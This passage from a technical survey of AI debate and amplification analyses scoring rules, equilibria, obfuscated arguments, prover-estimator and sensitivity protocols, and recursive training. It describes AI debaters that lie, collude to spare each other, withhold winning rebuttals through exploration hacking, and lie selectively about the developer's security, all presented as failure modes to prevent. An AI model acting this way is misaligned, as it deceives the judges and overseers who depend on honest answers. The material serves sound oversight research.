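Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Demski's essay that changing the scores could not solve this problem. If every statement has a rebuttal, nothing in the game distinguishes the honest statements, so no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the unique equilibrium.

One can prove this for any rule whose scores depend only on who rebutted, who conceded and when. A simpler game, in which statements have no content and players can only rebut or concede, has an equilibrium provided that distant turns matter little. The same strategies are also an equilibrium of the full game. If both players ignore what the statements say, neither can gain by paying attention to the truth, because the opponent's behaviour and the scores don't depend on it. In this equilibrium, the opener does no worse by lying than by telling the truth.

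The proof holds even if truth and falsehood are not interchangeable. Suppose players can also rebut false statements with further falsehoods. The mirror image then stops being an equilibrium, because a player facing a lie could answer with another lie and the opponent would concede. Honest play remains an equilibrium, since true statements still have no true rebuttals. This difference favours honesty somewhat, but one-sided and mixed play also remain equilibria. The proof does not cover a judge who can check some statements independently, as with the document that nobody could forge.

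Shah also argued that if arguments run out soon enough, an ordinary zero-sum debate already favours honesty. Suppose whoever makes the last convincing statement wins. A true statement on either of the first two turns has a convincing false rebuttal, but true statements on later turns have none. False statements always have true rebuttals. The result depends on how many turns the judge allows:

- With two turns, the responder always has the last word and wins.
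- With three turns, the opener has the last word and wins whether it starts with the truth or a lie.
- With four or more turns, an opener who tells the truth wins on the third turn, because its answer to the responder's lie has no rebuttal. An opener who lies loses on the fourth.

The three-turn case fits Shah's description of debates in between, where honesty usually pays but a dishonest policy can sometimes do equally well.

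The rules must also prevent players from avoiding each other's arguments. Demski imagined a player who breaks 2 + 2 = 4 into simple steps. The opponent disputes none of them, but argues that 2 + 2 must be 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, and challenges the first player to find the mistake. It can defend each false sum with another, so its argument never reaches a step that the judge can check. Shah preferred rules that make each side examine the other's argument, and suggested exploring both arguments in parallel, which would take about twice the work.

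### What each side conceded

Demski had wanted unequal scores because a dishonest player in a zero-sum debate might keep arguing in the hope of getting the last word. After the exchange, he added a note to the essay accepting that this was a weak reason. If a liar can always continue convincingly, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under Demski's scoring rule either, and if the liar can't, the unequal scores may be unnecessary. He concluded that the rule would help only in quite strange circumstances.

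He also accepted that a zero-sum debate can have an honest equilibrium even when everything has a rebuttal. The first player tells the truth, the second agrees, and they draw. But he called this equilibrium extremely weak, because the second player would be equally happy to lie and start an exchange that either side might win. A player who is honest except when honesty requires conceding does just as well against perfect opponents, and better against opponents who sometimes miss a lie. If conceding counts as a loss instead of a draw, the second player strictly prefers to keep arguing. With *s* = 0.2 and a rebuttal to everything, the second player would have the last word 44% of the time.

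Shah agreed that the equilibrium could be this weak, and that it weakens as more true statements have convincing false rebuttals. He still expected honesty because some true statements have no such rebuttal. He also withdrew his claim that Demski's premise implied a form of factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into parts they can check.

Demski was reluctant to assume that some true statements have no convincing false rebuttal, since people may be too easy to manipulate for that to hold, and preferred to assume that such rebuttals exist but are harder to find. Both accepted that this assumption could support an argument about what training produces, but it doesn't remove the dishonest equilibria among players who can find every rebuttal.

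### Whether debaters would spare each other

Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued that debate needs fully opposed rewards, in a passage that Demski quotes and answers. Suppose a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but would also carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

The argument works if the 5 points apply when the judge is not confused. Starting from an even chance, a debater who speaks up then wins 90% × 55% = 49.5% of the time. If confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, speaking up is worth 54.5%, which is better than the 50% from saying nothing. If confusion counts as a loss for both debaters, speaking up is worth only 49.5%, so the debater does better by saying nothing.

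Kovařík argued more broadly that when debaters' rewards aren't fully opposed, they will probably face a trade-off between exposing an opponent's flaws and protecting their shared total reward. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, he and Carey described the resulting bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

Demski's rule creates this trade-off because each convincing rebuttal adds 1 to one score and takes 2 from the other, reducing the total by 1. The total therefore reaches its maximum of 0 only when nobody rebuts anything. The equilibria partly support Kovařík's concern. The responder lets every opening lie pass in the mirror-image equilibrium, and also when the opener is the player who rebuts everything. In both cases the judge hears one unchallenged statement, as with a single adviser.

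But the responder stays silent because it expects the opener to answer any rebuttal, not because it wants to protect the shared total. The threat is credible, unlike the incumbent's price war, because the opener would gain a point by carrying it out. A simple pact never to rebut anything would fail, because either player could break it and safely earn a point. Honest play also reaches a total of 0, so the players' interest in a high total gives them no reason to prefer the mirror image. Kovařík's argument therefore shows that this kind of scoring can protect lies, but not that it necessarily does.

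Another commenter raised the standard objection that debaters whose rewards are not opposed may collude. Demski replied that this treats training too much like a negotiation between people. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, a training method that uses only immediate rewards produces betrayal. This is a good answer to the worry about a simple pact, but it doesn't rule out the equilibria in which the responder does not rebut lies, because these need no agreement. Demski suggested training each statement only on the judge's reaction to it and to the next statement. All four kinds of play remain equilibria under that scheme, because the decision to rebut already depends only on those two reactions.

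How the training method assigns rewards matters more when one model plays both sides. If each copy received the sum of the two scores, the best policy would be never to rebut, and the opening could be true or false. With opposed rewards, the sum is constant, so the model gains nothing by withholding a rebuttal.

### Later work on collusion

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to play both sides of such a debate. One copy solved a mathematics problem and the other argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, and the two copies' rewards for the verdict always added up to 1. The main failure they had to prevent was one copy exploiting the judge to beat the other, rather than the two colluding. In preliminary experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques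 and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments.

Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. The penalty for exceeding the limit makes the two sides' rewards slightly less opposed, because the other side doesn't gain what the critic loses. The penalty depends only on the critic's text, so the solver has nothing to offer in return for silence. But it can discourage a critic from raising a flaw that takes many words to explain, as in Kovařík's example. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep the critic from saying enough.

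Opposed rewards remove the debaters' shared benefit from silence only if the debaters try the rebuttals that would win during training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that a developer would have to rule out problems including exploration hacking, in which debaters avoid trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Two copies of a model could withhold winning rebuttals in this way even in a zero-sum game, if they cared about something other than the reward. Some experiments assume that this does not happen. For example, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) states that its simple form of debate relies on both debaters faithfully arguing against each other.

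In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether cooperation between debaters could be useful. They study debaters who don't know the judge's standard and have to learn it over many questions from the verdicts alone. The paper gives an example in which opposed debaters can answer half of the questions wrongly, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

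This case has one special question, whose answer is initially unknown, and many ordinary questions, whose answer is always no. The verdict on the special question reveals its answer. On an ordinary question, the proposer must guess which of two arguments the judge will accept, and an opposed responder can make it lose whenever it guesses wrong. The proposer therefore can't guarantee losing fewer than half of the rounds on average. Lechner and colleagues judge each debater by its worst case, so a proposer that keeps guessing at random on the special question still counts as optimal. If only that question comes up, half of the proposer's answers are wrong. A proposer that remembered the verdict would also count as optimal, so this failure comes from a tie between policies, as in feature debate.

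Their cooperating debaters share the aim of minimising wrong answers, whereas the colluding debaters in Kovařík's argument share a reward for seeming right. A trainer can't directly reward debaters for minimising wrong answers, because nobody observes the correct answers in this setting.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had language models work together to find where they disagreed, examine the evidence and either agree or isolate the central point in dispute. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. The result supports cooperation as a way of informing a judge, but the models cooperated because the procedure directed them to. It doesn't establish what models would do if training rewarded them for agreeing, which they could also do by settling on the same false answer.

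## Two recursive debate protocols with different guarantees

Recursive debate splits a claim into smaller claims, picks one, and repeats until it reaches something a person can judge. The prime-counting example worked this way, but it relied on Bob to spot which half of the range Alice had miscounted, which debaters with limited computing power often can't do. Two recent protocols allow for debaters who know that an argument is flawed but not where. In both, Alice does best by answering truthfully, but the two guarantees use different solution concepts and cover different things.

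### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

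Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges (the original example has two) and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run the quick test, so both know that one of the ten claims is false. Bob can't tell which without factoring the number. Guessing at each step is even less likely to succeed than in the prime-counting example, because the factor has more than 300 digits.

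An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. If Bob is the liar, he can say that some step of Alice's long proof must be wrong but that he doesn't know which. Any step the judge checks will be correct if Alice is honest, and almost certainly correct even if she isn't.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust arguments like the RSA example, so they didn't expect that example itself to defeat debate. They were more worried by their experiments with physics questions. One honest argument had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. They also gave a recipe for obfuscation, in which the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports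 the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

A reply that beats the obfuscated argument exists, so the complexity theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power still holds. But Bob has no practical way to compute that reply. Lying may therefore be Alice's best policy among those the debaters can follow. Equilibrium refinements don't help, because they only choose among those same policies.

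Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be either small or robust, where a robust argument fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. Bob can find a false step by redoing each step himself. The honest side therefore needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If the judge always gives the same answer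 to the same question, the honest side always wins, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

A second version allows for judges whose answers vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because she expects 75% of people to find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters check the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of judgements grows with the square of *K*, a constant that limits how much small shifts in people's answers can change the conclusion.

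The drawback is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, considers a model that has learned a quick shortcut from its training data. A version of the shortcut that people could check might be as long as the data itself, and Alice would have to write it all out. The judge's reading time is a much smaller problem. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that if a circuit of size *s* can compute the answer, the judge of a suitable debate needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the transcript, or about 23 bits for a circuit of size one million.

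The 2024 post also explored a way to keep recursion and expose obfuscation. Bob could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given range. If she claims to know and gets it wrong, he has shown that she can't answer such questions. This requires problems for which Bob can secretly prepare the solution, and the post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function. A commenter pointed out that Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply acknowledged that the idea needs a notion of similarity between problems that nobody knew how to formalise.

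### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps recursion but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks up the claim. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice then chooses which one to pursue. The debaters and the judge agree in advance on a rule for combining subclaims, a number of levels *d*, and a number ρ that limits how fragile an argument can be. The debate runs as follows:

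1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. Alice earns 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and the combining rule turns it into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false).
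4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing. These rewards have a weight of 1/ρ^*d* in the first round, and the weight grows by a factor of ρ each round.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for it, until they have completed *d* rounds.
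6. Alice says in which direction Bob's last probability is wrong. The judge rules on the last subclaim, and this ruling replaces the random verdict. The reward now has its full weight of 1.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the weights are 1/256 for the opening answer, then 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

In the factoring example, Bob says there is a 0% chance that the number is prime. When Alice presents her ten ranges, he says exactly one of her claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. The number is prime only if all ten claims hold, so the random verdict is always 0, which agrees with Bob's first estimate and earns Alice nothing. She then picks a range and says 90% is too low. If the judge could settle that claim, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero.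 She could expect to gain only if she had some idea where the factor was.

### How stability protects an honest prover

Bob could use the same trick against an honest argument. Whether it works depends on how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of twelve studies are sound and support it, and eight of them meet both conditions. To deny that the drug works, Bob has to cast doubt on at least two of the eight. He can spread the doubt by saying that two of them, chosen at random, are wrong. Under his claim, each of the eight has a 75% probability of being right, which is 25 percentage points too low, and the drug is certain to count as ineffective. If all twelve studies had to meet both conditions, and did, he could say that one of them, chosen at random, was wrong. Each probability would then be only about 8 points too low, and the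 drug would still be certain to count as ineffective.

A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, Bob gives the conclusion the wrong verdict with probability at most ρε whenever his probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. The majority in this example is 4-stable, while the rule that all twelve must hold is only 12-stable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrected the original definition, which had led to an error in the main theorem. The original limited changes in conditional probabilities, which depend on whether other subclaims are true, while the new definition uses each subclaim's overall probability.

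The growing rewards are matched to stability. Take the drug example with ρ = 4 and one level, and suppose Bob falsely says that there is a 0% chance that the drug works. Alice says "too low". If Bob then admits that the eight studies hold, the verdict is 1 and Alice earns a quarter of it, or 0.25. If he maintains his false claim, she earns nothing in that round, but she can pick one of the studies that he rated at 75%. The judge rules that it holds, and she earns 0.25 at full weight. Either way, Bob loses 0.25, when he could have lost only 1/16, or about 0.06, by telling the truth from the start.

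A fragile argument gives Alice less protection. Suppose each claim depends on ten subclaims that must all hold, and the debate has three levels. Bob can reduce his error from 100% to 10%, then 1%, then 0.1%, without any inconsistency. If ρ is still 4, an honest Alice then earns 0.001. If her argument had been 4-stable, she would have been guaranteed at least 1/256, or about 0.004.

### What the theorems guarantee

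Write *u* for 1/ρ^(*d*+1), the reward for the opening answer. The paper's Theorem 6.1 has two halves:

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim correctly for all but a fraction γ of questions, and that her decompositions are ρ-stable for all but a fraction γ. Then she has an honest policy that earns at least *u* on average, against any Bob, on all but 2γ of the questions.
- **Soundness.** For every policy Alice could follow, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to at most *u* times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η.

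Soundness doesn't require stability, so instability doesn't help a dishonest debater. But a correct argument that is unstable may fail to earn its full reward, which makes the scheme less useful.

These payoffs lead to a guarantee about equilibrium in Theorem 6.2. If η = ε*u* and Alice's arguments meet each of the two conditions for all but a fraction ε*u* of questions, then she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every Stackelberg equilibrium in which she leads. This also holds for approximate equilibria, provided that each player could gain less than ε*u* by changing strategy.

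The proof bounds Alice's payoff from above and below. Suppose she is wrong on a fraction *w* of questions. Some policy for Bob could hold her payoff to (1 − *w*)*u* + ε*u*, and Bob's actual policy is within ε*u* of his best reply, so she gets at most (1 − *w*)*u* + 2ε*u*. An honest policy would earn her at least (1 − 2ε)*u*, and her actual policy is within ε*u* of her best, so she gets at least (1 − 3ε)*u*. Both bounds can hold only if *w* is at most 5ε.

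### Why Alice has to commit first

The proof of soundness constructs a Bob for a given Alice. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of subclaims equally likely. Each step finds a simple test, built from Alice's policy, that distinguishes his probabilities from the true answers on average, and shifts the probabilities to correct the difference. A standard result about gradient descent shows that the process stops after a limited number of corrections. The finished Bob only has to repeat those corrections, so he can be fairly small.

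Nobody could run this procedure, because finding the corrections requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training would still have to find one. The corrections also depend on which questions and subclaims come up under Alice's current policy, so Bob may need new ones if she changes it.

If the players could randomise freely, the order of commitment wouldn't affect the value of the game, because Nash and Stackelberg equilibria have the same value in finite zero-sum games. Suppose Alice hides a flaw in the left or right half of an argument and Bob can check one half. If both can randomise, Bob finds the flaw half the time regardless of who commits first, but if neither can, whoever commits second always wins.

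Prover-estimator debate limits the size of the debaters' policies, which also limits how well they can randomise. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young proved that a player can get close to the game's value by choosing at random from a list of policies whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of policies open to the opponent. To get within 1% of the payoff range, Bob needs at most about 3,500 policies for every bit in the description of Alice's policy. If Alice is a large neural network, that could be trillions of policies, far too many for a Bob of similar size.

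Conitzer also distinguishes choosing at random which policy to commit to from committing to a lottery. If Alice tosses a coin once to decide where she will hide flaws, and Bob then trains against her, he learns the result. To keep him uncertain, she would have to toss the coin again in every debate.

The bound on Alice's errors holds in an approximate Nash equilibrium as well as a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the proof requires only that Bob's policy is close to a best reply to Alice's and that Alice gains little by switching to honesty. But if players can't randomise freely, a Nash equilibrium may not exist, as in the example of the two halves, whereas a finite game always has a Stackelberg equilibrium. The guarantee can fail if Bob leads, because Alice could then search for errors in his particular estimates, and the soundness result doesn't cover the case where he chooses first.

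### How close to equilibrium play has to be

With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly if neither player could gain as much as 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, by playing better. By comparison, the judge's final ruling alone can be worth up to 1.

The same small number limits how many questions can lack a suitable argument. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim for all but about 4 questions in 100,000, and her decompositions must be stable for all but the same fraction.

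Bob's size is also a concern. The paper describes his computing effort as comparable to Alice's, and its bound on that effort grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η², where *n* is the length of the question. With five subclaims per level and the other numbers as above, this is about 10¹⁵ times *n*, ignoring an unknown constant factor. This is a worst-case upper bound, so a trained Bob might need far less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

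The paper suggests using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. If she answers 95% of questions correctly instead of all of them, the payoff the theorem allows her falls by only about 0.0002. If payoffs typically vary by 0.1 from one debate to the next, it would take about 6 million debates to estimate the average to within 0.00004, about a fifth of that drop.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

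*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same kind of stable argument more simply. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true, and her answers must imply the claim under the agreed combining rule. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Bob objects and Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with it. After *d* levels, the judge rules on the remaining claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

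The test for sensitivity also determines how Bob picks subclaims. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. This smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the stability ρ. Bob objects if it is above the agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

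When Alice says that eight of twelve studies support the drug, her conclusion fails only if she is wrong about at least two of those eight. Bob gives each of the eight a weight of 1/2, for a total of 4, and picks each with probability 1/8. If Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a study she is wrong about with probability at least 2/8. If the conclusion also required a particular document to be genuine, that document would get a weight of 1, bringing the total to 5, and Bob would pick it with probability 1/5. His chance of finding an error would then be at least 1/5, whether the problem was the document or two of the studies.

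If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single error among the 50 would overturn her majority. The sensitivity is 50, so with a limit of 4, Bob objects and wins.

The proof repeats the same step at each level. Suppose Alice's current claim is false. Her answers to the subclaims imply it, but the true answers don't, so the subclaims she got wrong form a set large enough to overturn the claim. That set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim she got wrong with probability at least 1/ρ. After *d* levels, the probability that she has already lost or is defending a false claim the judge can check is at least 1/ρ^*d*.

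With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in each run. If a single loss is enough to reject Alice's answer, he catches a false one within 293 runs with 99% probability, since (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 0.01. Twelve subclaims at each of three levels lead to 1,728 final claims, so 293 runs take far fewer judgements than checking every claim. If all twelve subclaims had to hold at every level, the chance of catching a false answer would be 1 in 1,728 per run, and reaching 99% with random runs would take about 8,000 judgements.

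Within this framework, no protocol can do much better. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all different, then reaching the right verdict with probability 1 − ε requires at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* judgements. In the example, this comes to 63 for 99% accuracy. The count includes judgements that an honest Bob makes himself by predicting what the judge would decide. (Doubly-efficient debate asks the judge for very few judgements, but Bob may have to check every step himself.)

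The eight studies illustrate why. Suppose someone can check only one of them. A randomly chosen pair includes the checked study a quarter of the time, so some pair must escape the check at least three-quarters of the time. Making both studies in that pair false reverses the right answer, but the checker usually sees no difference.

### In what sense honesty is dominant

The paper describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Alice, this is exactly true if she has a stable argument for the right answer and can answer every subclaim correctly. She then wins every run whatever Bob does, so no other policy can do better, though lying can do equally well against a careless Bob who always checks the same study.

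In a single run, however, Alice may gain little by being honest rather than lying. If Bob follows the sampling rule, she can win up to 63 runs in 64 with a lie. If a win is worth 1, she could therefore lie 64% of the time and still be within 0.01 of her best payoff. With 293 runs and rejection after a single loss, she could lie only about 1% of the time and stay within the same margin.

Honesty is no longer dominant for Alice when she has only a fragile argument for the truth, because Bob objects to it and she always loses. The sensitivity test uses her own answers, which can be false, so she may be able to invent a stable-looking argument for the wrong answer. That argument could win up to 63 times in 64 in a single run and up to 1% of the time after 293 runs. Letting her decline to answer for a small reward, such as 2% of a win, could remove this reason to lie.

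Bob's sampling rule isn't dominant in a single run. If he knew that Alice always lied about the same two studies, he could check one of them and win every time, instead of a quarter of the time. The rule gives him the best guarantee against an Alice he knows nothing about. Repetition makes it approximately dominant. After 293 runs, he wins at least 99% of the time against any false answer, so no other policy could improve his result by more than 1 percentage point.

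Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so a short program could carry out the sampling rule. His decision node in the influence diagram would then become a chance node. With Alice as the only decision-maker, there would be no equilibrium to select. A trained Bob would be less dependable. If Alice is always honest, he loses whatever he does, so training gives him no reason to keep sampling properly. Similarly, the reviewer in the earlier example had no reason to keep rebutting lies it never heard.

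Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second debater. They object that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. Their protocols let one system prove the result of a long computation to a checker who looks at only a small sample of the judgements used in it. One group of protocols works if the result would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of those judgements. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, this robustness is a special case of low sensitivity at a single step, with equal weights on all the judgements. The single-prover protocols require the whole computation to be written as an explicit circuit in advance, whereas Alice can break up her claims during the debate.

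### One known opponent or every opponent

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can keep Alice from profiting by lying, but the strategy he needs may depend on hers. In the newer protocol, Bob has a single strategy that does this whatever strategy Alice uses.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Solution concept | Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice leading | Dominant strategies, approximately for Bob |
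| Bob's policy | Depends on Alice's | The same for every Alice |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over many questions | Each question separately |
| With ρ = 4 and three levels | Over 95% of answers are correct if play is within 0.00004 of equilibrium | A false answer survives 293 runs at most 1% of the time |

The difference between averages and individual questions matters when errors are concentrated. Suppose one question in a hundred is about the security of the developer's own systems, and Alice lies only on those. She still answers 99% of questions correctly, which is consistent with the guarantee for prover-estimator debate. The sensitivity protocol would catch each of those lies with 99% probability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that its payoffs are only imperfectly correlated with correctness on any one question. It suggests that an average-case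 analysis is necessary, but leaves formalising this as an open question.

The protocols also differ in what Bob has to know. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented an earlier version of the prover-estimator protocol, and a commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where a flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the two debaters have access to the same methods, as copies of one model would, and that the guarantee wouldn't hold if Alice were a stronger or very different model. Random sampling works equally well whether or not Alice knows where her errors are, so it doesn't require the debaters to have access to the same methods.

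### What both protocols assume

Both theorems assume that the judge answers simple questions correctly. Even rare mistakes can undo the benefit of repetition. If the judge wrongly rules against a true claim 1% of the time, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of getting through 293 runs without a loss. The protocol could allow her a few losses, but it would then need more runs to tell her apart from a liar. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judge errors as an open problem for doubly-efficient debate.

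Repetition can't correct a consistent bias. If a judge always accepts false claims of a certain kind, Alice can make sure that all her errors end in claims of that kind, and repeating the debate won't catch her. When a commenter raised the possibility of biased judges, Irving replied that safety depends on two separate conditions. The full process of human judgement must be safe, even with small disturbances, if people had time to carry all of it out, and training by debate must produce something close to that process. Bias can make the full process unsafe, and then a good debate protocol may not be enough.

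The judge and debaters must also agree on a correct rule for combining subclaims. If a majority of studies can support a drug that doesn't work, both protocols can lead to the wrong answer even when Alice says nothing false about the studies.

The remaining assumption is that true answers have stable arguments. In the comments on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the theory but said that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had been concerned with how to recognise honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated is always a way to avoid being misled, but it also rejects some good arguments. She also said that stability ruled out proofs and other arguments in which every step has to be right. The corrected definition still allows such arguments, but ρ then equals the number of steps at each level, so recursion no longer saves much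 work compared with checking everything.

How often this matters is an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the claims at the bottom, though the judge would have to recognise when evidence is independent. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments by using several independent lines of evidence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematics, where a single wrong step can ruin a proof, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

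## Amplification as a single learner, a fixed point and a team

Unlike debate, amplification has no opponent. Whether it is a game depends on how we represent the copies of the system that help the person. If the copies are fixed tools, the system in training is the only decision-maker and there is no equilibrium to select. If the copies change along with the system, or if their rewards depend on one another's choices, there can be several stable outcomes.

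### How the training works

Christiano and colleagues write *X* for the system in training and Amplify(*X*) for the person working with several copies of it. Their training runs four processes at the same time:

1. The person answers sample questions with help from *X*. For each question, the person poses a fixed number of subquestions, reads *X*'s replies and gives a final answer.
2. A second model learns from records of this work to predict which subquestions the person will ask and how the person will combine the replies.
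3. The second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions with help from *X*.
4. *X* learns to predict those final answers from the questions alone.

In one of their five tasks, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is which item a given one reaches after, say, 20 applications of the rule. The program that stood in for the person asks *X* which item it reaches after 10 applications, and then which item that one reaches after 10 more. Repeated halving leads to questions about a single application, which the program can look up without *X*'s help. Training on this task required about 7,000 calls to the program. *X* learns to answer in one step, so it does not have to keep the halving method and may find a completely different one.

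The only standard for a good answer in this process is how the person combines the replies, so *X* can predict its targets perfectly and still be wrong about the world.

Everitt and colleagues drew a version with separate stages. Older systems answer the simpler questions, the user combines their answers into a guess at the correct answer to the original question, and a newer system earns its reward by matching that guess. The newer system's answer is the only decision in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues noted that a multi-agent diagram could treat the older systems as agents too, but found that this complicated the drawing without adding much insight, because how the older systems run can count as "an implementation detail". Treating it that way is reasonable if the older systems have stopped learning, but not if they are still changing or their rewards depend on what other helpers do.

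### Frozen helpers

Suppose developers train one system to imitate the person working alone and then freeze it. Next they train a second system to imitate the person working with the first, freeze that one too, and so on. At every stage the frozen systems follow fixed rules, so they are chance nodes. No path runs from the new system's answer to its target, so it has no incentive to control the target. Its best policy is to predict the answer the person gives with the frozen systems' help, and this holds under every solution concept because nobody else is making a decision.

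Small errors can still build up from stage to stage. In the task with 64 items, each halving needs two correct replies. Suppose a system randomly fails to reproduce its target 1% of the time, and any wrong reply makes the result wrong. Accuracy is then 99% after one halving, 97% after two and about 73% (0.99³¹) after five, which is enough for 63 applications of the rule. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of this effect. *X* was always less accurate than the target it imitated, and the target was slightly less accurate than *X* had been on questions one level easier.

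Some recent training methods also keep the helpers or the targets fixed. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to call itself on parts of a problem, using filtered records of a 480-billion-parameter model doing the same. The smaller model's answers can't affect those records.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, Kimi K2.5. Its developers used rewards to train the main agent, which hands out subtasks, while the helpers stayed at an older version. The main agent therefore also faced a single-agent problem. But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) says that the helpers were frozen only at first and then trained jointly with the main agent, so one system may need different diagrams at different times.

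Freezing also fixes the helpers only during training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Coordination* that developers may afterwards use the updated model in both roles. The main agent then works with helpers it never trained with, so a policy that was optimal with the old helpers may not be with the new ones.

### A system that helps to set its own target

Christiano and colleagues did not freeze the helpers. Because their four processes ran in parallel, the copies that helped to produce the targets changed as *X* changed, and they describe *X* as chasing a moving target. The diagram then needs a path that the version with frozen helpers lacks:

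*X*'s replies → Person's answer → Target → *X*'s reward

Everitt and colleagues discuss the same kind of path in a system that predicts share prices. Investors who trust a forecast that a company's shares will soon be worthless may bankrupt the company, making the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy. One remedy is to cut the path by rewarding the system for what would have happened if nobody had read its forecast. Freezing the helpers cuts the corresponding path in amplification.

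Whether *X* has an incentive to use the path depends on how training assigns credit. In the supervised learning that Christiano and colleagues used, each target is already fixed when *X* trains on it, so *X* gets no credit for having made the target easier to predict. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers a system that chooses its answers for their consequences. Such a system might give simpler, less useful answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict.

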